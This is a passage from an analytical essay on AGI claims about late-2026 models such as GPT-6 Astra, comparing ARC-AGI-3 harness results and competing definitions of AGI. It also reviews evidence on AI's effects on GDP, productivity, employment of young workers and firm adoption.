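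On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, an eightfold improvement in less than two months. Much of the press coverage instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

Later models show the same gap. The first column of figures comes from Faisal and, for the first Astra, from ARC Prize. The second gives the highest score that ARC Prize has published for each model:

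| Model | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with its provider's memory features, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads without them.

Both ways of testing are defensible. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI in July that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes. But customers use these models with the memory features switched on. The human testers had no scratch pad and could not run code, but they kept their memory from one move to the next.

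A more elaborate harness can raise scores much further. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the same network. The higher score is slightly inflated because they reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, but that can't account for most of the improvement. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used a much smaller open model that could run on a single graphics card, gave it files for recording the rules it had confirmed or ruled out, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

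These results affect how to interpret the zero for memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, because a model that can't store memories may work very well inside software that stores them. Anyone who asks whether "GPT-6" is general first has to decide whether "GPT-6" includes that software.

Astra learned the games efficiently, whichever harness one prefers. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. In another experiment, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what it saw.

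ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, and plans to release it in early 2027.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Others were less cautious. When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026 by the AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference, points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

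The society therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the past 75 years. Some test conversation, like Alan Turing's imitation game, for which the society cites evidence from earlier GPT models. Others require a body, like Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's proposal that a machine should go into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, a system must be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

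Astra's results vary greatly from test to test. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had yet run several of the other proposed tests on it. The society concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists, and that the evidence covers some of the proposed components of general intelligence but not others.

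It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only formalised and checked it.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was more impressed than usual. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated to see Astra building them. But he doubted that success in closed games would carry over to open-ended work, and he expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer.

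Later evidence supports him so far. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it would expect of an employee.

### Why the definitions disagree

The disagreement is not mainly about what the systems can do. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones, a researcher at the Universidad Internacional de Investigación México, used six kinds of definition of AGI to assess the claim that current systems qualify because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

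| What the definition counts | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position in a scheme of levels, such as DeepMind's | No |
| A profile of human abilities, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
| Efficiency in learning skills, as in Chollet | No |
| Replacement of paid labour | Undecided without evidence that it replaces workers |
| Nothing, because the term is unfit for a yes-or-no verdict | No answer |

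He chose the definitions and did the scoring himself, so someone else might fill in the table differently. The evidence is also from 2024 and 2025. The most outdated row is learning efficiency, where he relied on the 24% result from the 2025 ARC competition.

He concludes more broadly that more evidence about capabilities won't end the dispute, because the definitions measure different quantities. Evidence can't settle what the word "AGI" should mean, but it can settle each quantity separately. For example, no leading model could learn ARC Prize's games in March 2026, but one could by September. People who had disagreed about AGI could all accept that result.

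Verdicts on whether current systems are general differ for four reasons. The most important is jaggedness, which means that a system is very good at some tasks but weak at others that people find similar or easier. If a system did everything equally well, every reasonable list of tasks would give about the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, yet in the standard harness it failed at games that ordinary people enjoy. Such a model looks far beyond human level on a list heavy on mathematics and hopeless on one heavy on games.

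Definitions also differ in which people they compare machines with. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult, while DeepMind's grid uses percentiles of adults who already have the relevant skill. ARC-AGI-3 uses the median person among those who completed a level. This is a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried, because not everyone completes every level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public games. Its own harness had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games to 38.3%, which is low against a standard of 100% but not far from the average tester's estimated score.

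Measuring generality also requires deciding which tasks count. Leaving out touch and movement makes it much easier for a language model to qualify, while the Wozniak test would exclude every system without a robot body. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work. Weighting abilities equally is also a choice, and it leads Hendrycks and colleagues to give speed at simple tasks as much weight as all of mathematics. Aguilera Briones adds that phrases like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" also leave out the conditions of the test, such as how much help and effort each side gets.

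The last cause is that some people gain from a particular verdict. An announcement that AGI has arrived can raise a company's value, trigger or delay regulation, and change contractual rights. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's chief executive has questioned whether "AGI" is a useful term while the company raises money on the promise of building it. He compares a definition written by an AI company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. This doesn't make either one false, but before adopting one, a public body should ask who wrote it, who profits, who certifies the result and who can change it later.

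Huang sells the chips that train these models and Brockman helps run the company that made Astra, so both have a stake in whether current systems count as AGI. So do critics who have spent years arguing that language models are a dead end. The best protection against bias is to agree on the test before anyone knows the result, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks. Some people, including the policy researcher Helen Toner, would rather stop using the term.

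### Whether generality is the right aim

Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv reject the standard that most of these definitions share, arguing that humans are not general at all. Evolution made people very good at what mattered for survival, such as walking, seeing and planning, and people call this range "general" because they can't perceive what lies outside it. Their main example is chess, where Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player ever, loses easily to a program that is not especially hard to write. In their view, he is good only compared with other people, who are bad at chess.

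They also give a theoretical argument. The "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem, so a system that does well on some problems must do worse on others. And if a system spreads limited energy over an unlimited number of tasks, the share for each approaches zero. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers built it for that one purpose. They doubt that a machine that also had to fold laundry would predict them as well.

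One proposed alternative to general intelligence is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. The measure is how quickly the system learns a new skill. This is close to Chollet's definition, but it drops the word "general" and doesn't treat human performance as the standard.

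Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He claims only that a brain, like a computer, could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

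They are right about that, but it matters less than they suggest. Nearly all the problems the theorem covers, such as predicting a list of random digits, have no pattern to learn, and nobody needs to solve them. The tasks people care about overlap heavily. Reading helps with law, medicine and programming, and arithmetic is useful in most jobs, so learning one task can make a system better at others. This is how language models came to translate, program and prove theorems after training on a single objective.

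Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that shared structure can help, and point out that many large models send each query to specialised parts of their own network. But such a model is still one general model to the person using it. Goldfeder and colleagues' goal, a system that could learn to beat people at any human task, would be more capable than the well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. And since Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined, the argument over which tasks count would start again.

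Their emphasis on speed of learning is more valuable than their attack on generality. In the economic argument for AGI, machines add to the workforce only if they can follow people into new tasks. A company that could train a specialist model for any new job in a day would meet that condition as well as a company with one model that did everything. If each specialist model took a year and a team of engineers, workers could keep moving to new tasks before machines learned them, as they have in the past.

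## How large is the measured economic effect so far?

By late 2026, building AI had visibly changed the American economy, but the gains from using it were still too small to identify confidently in national statistics. In trials, AI has made people much faster at some tasks and slower at others. Most firms report little change. Employment has weakened for young workers in jobs that AI can partly do, though researchers disagree about whether AI is the cause.

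Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, combines two different effects of AI. When a company builds a data centre in Ohio, the construction work adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses the computers for anything worthwhile. When a law firm uses AI to handle more cases in the same hours, the extra cases add to GDP too. Only the second effect is evidence that AI can do people's work, and the argument that AI will transform society depends on that ability.

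### Growth from building AI

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate assumes the quarter's pace lasts a year, so output rose by about 1.1% in the quarter itself. The bureau's first estimate of the annual rate was 3.4%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the revision to consumer spending and to stronger investment in AI and software. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that, even in the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment was growing at a rate of 37.4%.

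Counting AI investment without subtracting imports makes AI's contribution to growth look larger than it was, because much of the equipment comes from abroad. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up spending and then subtracting imports, since other countries produced those. An American firm that buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan adds $30,000 to investment and $30,000 to imports, so GDP stays the same. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips took away. His comparison does not separate out the construction of data centres, which is mostly domestic work.

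In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates the effect of the whole boom by using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to simulate what would have happened without it. Spending on data centres and their equipment was about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP spent on domestic production. In the simulation, which also allows for the higher interest rates that extra demand brings, GDP is likewise about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. Including the extra spending encouraged by the boom's rise in share prices doubles the effect to 0.6%.

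The result depends heavily on how much of the spending goes to imports. Federal Reserve staff economists put that share at about half, according to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. With that share, the domestic part of the extra spending would be 0.65% of GDP. Because the boom began in mid-2024, this would average only about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. Some of the money would also have been spent on other things without the boom. Furman notes that private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

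### National productivity

In the staff paper itself, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also look for gains from use. The Federal Reserve published the paper on 12 November 2026, but they completed most of the analysis in June, before GPT-6 Astra and the third-quarter figures. They find that AI's effects on employment and national productivity "appear to be small so far", although they expect large and lasting productivity gains eventually.

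More than 40% of American workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10% used it every day, according to 金融界's report on the paper. Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from about 20%, in the Census Bureau's survey, to 78%, depending on how the question is worded, which firms are included and how much weight large firms get. Firms that use AI tend to limit it to a few functions, such as IT, marketing and human resources.

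American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the improvement came too early for AI to have caused it. The figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) fit their view. Output per hour grew by 1.5% a year from late 2007 to late 2019 and has grown by 2.3% a year since. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, three years into the faster period, and many firms took longer still to adopt it. AI therefore can't have started the speedup, but it may have contributed later, since the earlier causes may have faded just as AI began to help.

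The newest figures are stronger. On 8 December 2026, the BLS reported that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. Output grew while total hours stayed the same, as one would expect if AI were doing more of the work. But one quarter is weak evidence, because turning a quarterly change into an annual rate multiplies any error by about four. Over the whole year, output per hour rose by 2.4%, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. In November, Furman thought he could see a small AI effect on productivity "if you squint", but called the signs debatable.

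### The information sector

If AI is raising productivity, the gains should appear first in industries that use it heavily. In October 2026 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis looked at the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) gives these figures for growth in output per worker:

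| | Information sector | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 13.70% | 2.17% |
| Average per year, 2010 to 2026 | 7.68% | 1.22% |

The sector was already improving about six times as fast as the economy before ChatGPT, so it is more useful to compare its recent growth with its own past than with the rest of the economy. It grew about six percentage points faster than usual. The sector employs only 1.8% of American workers but produces about 5% of the country's output, so six extra points there would add about 0.3 points to national growth.

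The economists say only that AI may be the reason. They did not compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, and cutting staff for other reasons would also raise output per worker, at least for a while. The sector also includes data centres, which can rent more computing power to AI companies with hardly any extra staff. This raises the sector's output whether or not the customers get anything useful from it, so part of the 13.70% could come from selling AI rather than using it.

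Separating the two is difficult because the national accounts have no line for AI. Highfill and Samuels (2026) tried to estimate its effect indirectly across industries in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI is associated with higher productivity and a shift towards younger and less educated workers. The results became less robust when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

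### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own firms. The interviews ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. About 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. ITPro reports that 90% of firms had seen no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% had seen none on productivity.

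The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain is less than half a percentage point a year. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Executives in another survey were more positive about AI's effects so far. For *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives at American firms. The executives said AI had made their workers more productive, mainly by helping with new products and with demand, and less by cutting costs. But the gains they perceived were larger than the gains measured from their firms' results. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay before better work brings in revenue. The executives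 may instead have been too optimistic. No executive can observe how the firm would have done without AI, so both surveys collect informed guesses, including those of the 89% who saw no gain.

### Young workers

Several studies have found that employment fell among people starting their careers. The best known, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from a large American payroll company. As summarised in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), the study found that after the release of ChatGPT, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. An occupation counts as exposed if a language model could in theory speed up many of its tasks, whether or not employers use one. The study found hardly any corresponding change in pay.

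Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in public data. They compared employment in 2021–22 with employment at the end of 2025, for two age groups and two groups of industries. Converted from their logarithms to percentages, with the last figure worked out from the others, the changes were roughly:

| | Most exposed industries | Other industries |
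|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −13% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44 | +2% | +7% |

Among young workers, employment in exposed industries fell by 20% relative to other industries (0.87 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 0.80). Among older workers, it fell by about 5%. Dividing the ratio for young workers by the ratio for older workers (0.80 ÷ 0.95) gives a relative fall of 16% for the young, the same as in the payroll records. This method removes the effect of anything that affects all young workers equally, such as a general reluctance to hire graduates, and of anything that affects everyone in exposed industries equally.

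The method can't remove a shock that hits young workers in exposed industries hardest for some reason other than AI, and Meng and Chen show that such shocks have happened before. They applied it to the periods around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before language models existed, and found relative falls in young workers' employment of about 15% and 18%. Exposed industries also shed older workers in those recessions, whereas this time employment of older workers there seems to have risen slightly. That fits the idea that AI replaces beginners more easily than experienced staff, but the rise is too small to be sure of.

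Their second source, a monthly household survey that runs to September 2026, shows a relative fall of 12%. This shrank to 2%, which could easily be chance, when they weighted every combination of occupation and state equally. The number of young people in exposed occupations had hardly changed, so the relative fall came mostly from changes in the comparison groups.

Interest rates are another possible cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026), reviewed in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, point out that exposed jobs are concentrated in finance, information and professional services, which suffer when borrowing becomes expensive. Advertisements for exposed jobs began to fall before ChatGPT came out, around the time the Federal Reserve started raising rates sharply. Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations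 in the household survey. This result need not contradict the payroll study, because a loss confined to the youngest workers could disappear in an average over all ages.

Studies that observe which employers use AI should be better at identifying the cause, but they disagree too. Meng and Chen report that one American study found that firms hired fewer junior staff after adopting AI, while another found that adopting Copilot, an AI assistant, was associated with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no fall in early-career employment linked to adoption. Their earlier *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no effect on earnings or hours. It ruled out an average effect of more than 1%, but covered only the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

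### Trials of single tasks

The largest measured gains are in studies of individual tasks. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and short reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% better. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as a company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gains went mostly to beginners, while the best agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well.

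By contrast, AI slowed experienced programmers down in one trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks on open-source software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Because these developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work, executives' estimates for whole companies deserve some caution.

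METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published its first results in February 2026. Developers from the original group now seemed to take 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or withheld some tasks to avoid working without AI. The original slowdown was real for those developers and tools, but it doesn't show how the agents available in late 2026 affect developers' speed.

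A percentage gain on one task is also smaller when measured across a whole firm. Suppose someone at a consulting firm spends a fifth of the week writing proposals, and AI cuts that time by 40%, the reduction found in Noy and Zhang's trial. This saves 8% of the week, or about three hours. If one employee in ten uses AI this way, the firm saves 0.8% of its working hours.

The time saved increases the firm's output only if its staff spend those hours on something it can sell. If the one partner who approves proposals has time for six a week, drafting ten will not bring in more work. And if rival firms also write better proposals, they may all compete harder for the same contracts. Similarly, when support agents resolve 15% more problems per hour, the number of customer problems doesn't rise to match, so their employer gains by needing fewer agents. The country's output rises only when the agents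 who are no longer needed find other useful work.

### What the statistics could miss

A real gain of this kind could easily be too small to notice in national figures. Suppose the tenth of American workers who use AI every day had become 10% more productive over three years and nobody else had gained anything. National productivity would then be 1% higher, which is about a third of a percentage point of extra growth each year. The BLS first estimated productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1%, then raised it to 2.4% a month later, a routine revision about as large as the extra annual growth in this example.

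An even bigger gain could go unrecognised, because nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Average productivity growth differed by 0.8 percentage points a year between the last two business cycles, mostly for reasons unrelated to language models. AI could be adding half a point a year while something else reduces growth by the same amount. A full point a year would be harder to miss, since output per hour would be 3% higher after three years than it would have been otherwise. GDP also leaves out most of the benefit people get from using free AI services at home. About half of American adults used AI at home in 2025, according to 金融界.

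Job losses can also be hard to see in aggregate statistics. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 2% of all employment and 16% of their jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by only 0.3%, and hiring elsewhere could offset that. But the statistics would clearly show the kind of growth that Binder and Cunningham calculate for a fully automated economy, with output doubling every year or so.

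## Why has the measured effect been small?

The most direct reason is that AI still does very little of the economy's work. By one estimate, people in mid-2026 used it for about one in seventy of the tasks in American jobs, and even a large saving on so few tasks barely changes national output. The low share is harder to explain. Firms may need years to reorganise, the tasks that AI can't do may slow down the ones it can, or current systems may lack abilities that employers need. All three could be true, but only some would mean that generality was the wrong thing to measure.

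### Adding up the savings

Economists often estimate AI's effect on a country's productivity by multiplying four numbers:

productivity gain = share of work AI can help with × share of that work where people use it × saving in labour cost × labour's share of the total cost

Productivity here means output per unit of all inputs, including capital. Suppose wages make up 60% of a task's cost and AI cuts that wage bill by 30%. The task becomes 18% cheaper. If such tasks account for 5% of the economy, the same total output takes 0.9% fewer resources.

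Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, used this method in 2024 to forecast a gain of only 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula and got ten times as much, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute belonging to the AI company Anthropic, estimate the inputs for mid-2026. Multiplying them gives the gain so far:

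| Input | Acemoglu's forecast | Aghion and Bunel's forecast | Mid-2026, from Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can help with | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| Share of it where people use AI | 23% | 50% | 10% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 26–36% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | About 0.3% so far |

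A total gain of 0.3% is no bigger than a routine revision to the statistics, so nobody should expect to see it there.

Later work has changed some of Acemoglu's inputs more than others. His 20% came from a study that sorted tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) points out that a score of 0.5 in that study meant AI could do 50% to 90% of a task. Acemoglu took it to mean exactly half and left those tasks out. Arnon includes them, gives more weight to some others, and gets 40%.

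The saving in labour cost has changed less. Arnon averaged seven studies and got about 25%, close to Acemoglu's figure, though most of the tools in those studies are now old. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects a 175% productivity boost from better models and converts this into a 20% gain for the whole economy over ten years. That gain is much too high because the calculation treats the 175% boost as a 175% cost saving, when someone who does 2.75 times as much work in an hour costs 64% less per task. It also leaves out the share of tasks where using AI is worthwhile. Correcting the cost saving and using Acemoglu's 23% for that share reduces the gain to 1.7%.

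The 23% is the most doubtful of Acemoglu's numbers because it came from research on computer vision, not language models. It should also rise as AI gets cheaper. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. Even so, Acemoglu has hardly changed his forecast. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he still expected a gain of about 0.55% over the next decade.

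On the mid-2026 numbers, the gain is limited more by how rarely people use AI than by how much work it can help with. If people used AI every time it could help with the 14% of work it already affects, the gain would rise from 0.3% to about 3%. If AI could instead help with all cognitive work, but people used it as rarely as they do now, the gain would be only 1.3%. The 10% figure for use is partly a judgement, since Korinek and colleagues had to infer it from surveys of firms, but it would have to be more than twice as high to reverse this result.

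### Slow reorganisation

Economists call electricity and computers *general-purpose technologies*, meaning technologies that spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Carollo and colleagues think AI has all three traits. "General" here describes how many uses people find for a technology, so a general-purpose technology need not be intelligent.

Such technologies have usually taken a long time to produce large gains. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one central shaft, so the machines had to stand near it. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the factory around the flow of work. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that these gains took decades of further investment. It also cites a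 study in which firms that bought computers and let employees make more decisions gained three to five times as much as firms that only bought computers.

Reorganising can even lower measured productivity at first. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a month, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to 90. The ten are developing a better way of working, but statisticians don't count that as output, so measured productivity falls by 10%. When the ten return to their old jobs, the firm makes 120 units with the same staff. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, because a graph of it dips before it climbs.

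Some evidence points to a J-curve among firms that use AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports Census Bureau data in which industrial AI disrupted production at first and later improved it at most firms. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large American companies in the early stages of adopting AI were 1% to 3% less profitable than non-adopters, while those that had built it deeply into their work were about 6% more profitable. But well-run companies may be both more profitable and quicker to adopt AI. The same study found no significant link between AI and revenue per employee, a closer measure of productivity than profit.

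People have taken up AI quickly, but using it thoroughly takes time. Arnon finds that earlier workplace technologies took about ten years to reach 40% to 50% of workers, whereas AI passed 40% in less than four. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's records of its product for large organisations. The amount of text the product generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that already had it. The researchers conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

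Anyone can excuse a disappointing result by saying the gains need more time, so this explanation needs a date by which they should appear. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) that the American data for 2025 suggested a move from investment to a "harvest phase", in which the gains start to appear, though he wanted several more periods of growth before calling it a trend.

### Bottlenecks

A job consists of several tasks, and the ones AI doesn't speed up soon take most of the time. If a job has ten tasks of an hour each and AI makes eight of them ten times faster, those eight take 48 minutes in total, but the other two still take two hours. The job then takes 2 hours 48 minutes, which is about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did the eight tasks instantly, the job would still take two hours, so speeding up those eight alone can't make it more than five times faster. Making a ninth task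 ten times faster would help more, because the job would then take 1 hour 54 minutes.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found the same thing in software. For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) they followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased their output by very different amounts at different stages:

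| Stage | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Released versions | 1.3 times |

People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate these increases. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. In any case, a busy project would not obviously explain why the increase shrinks so much between writing code and releasing it. The researchers attribute the shrinkage to the human work of reviewing changes and managing releases.

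They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, which are useful only in pairs, and one in the formula for capital and labour given earlier. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights, which I choose here only for simplicity, the formula is:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

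If code and human effort both start at 1, output also starts at 1. Ten times as much code with the same human effort raises output by only 26%, and unlimited code would raise it by almost the same amount.

Even a released program may have no effect if nobody wants it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across the marketplaces they studied, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

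The same limit applies between industries. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only opinion articles and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the economy may only double, because people still want buildings and articles can't replace them. As articles become cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on buildings. For this reason, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) lists continued high spending on whatever AI automates as one of the conditions for very fast growth.

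Bottlenecks alone can't explain the small effect. Nothing like a 3.6-fold speedup appears in the national figures, where even a 30% rise in finished output across all office work would be obvious. Either AI leaves people with far more than two tasks in ten to do themselves, or they seldom use it where it would help.

### Missing abilities

AI may also lack abilities that employees need but that tests of breadth largely ignore. The most obvious is reliability, which matters because somebody has to check unreliable work.

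Suppose a report takes an hour to write. AI drafts it in five minutes, an employee spends 20 minutes checking the draft, and one draft in four is so bad that the employee has to write the report from scratch. The average time is 5 + 20 + 15 = 40 minutes, a saving of a third. If three drafts in five were bad, the average would be 61 minutes and the employee would be faster without AI. But if the drafts were good enough to send without checking, each report would take five minutes. Most of the benefit therefore comes when the system becomes reliable enough for people to stop checking. Acemoglu gave the example of medicine in Fortune (2024), writing that AI could help doctors with diagnosis and treatment, but only if it became much more reliable.

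Memory and learning matter for a similar reason. A new bookkeeper needs a lot of help in the first month, but after six months knows which supplier sends every invoice twice and which manager must approve travel, and needs little supervision. Because a language model retains nothing from one job to the next, someone has to put all this into its notes, including things that experienced staff know but have never written down. The model may therefore need as much supervision after six months as it did at the start.

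*From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) argues that generality and ease of use help AI spread quickly, while its limited accuracy makes the gains uneven. This fits the pattern of widespread use and small effects. People try AI because it can attempt almost anything, but they save much time only where its answers are dependable. The argument also fits Epoch AI's finding that even the best models fell short of an employee's standard.

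Some people already get far more out of the same models, which is evidence against this explanation. Brynjolfsson describes "a small cohort of power users" who have agents carry out whole workflows. Software can also supply some of the missing memory, as it did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Where that works, the obstacle is the effort of setting it up, so the explanation is again slow reorganisation. But good notes won't help much if the model fails at random to use one of them.

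### Benefits that the statistics miss

Some of the benefit may not appear in GDP. Someone who used to pay $50 for a translation and now gets one free from a chatbot has the same translation and an extra $50. The free translation adds nothing to GDP, which falls by $50 unless the person spends the money on something else. Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. If a lawyer uses AI to write a clearer contract for the same fee, statisticians will probably record no increase in output.

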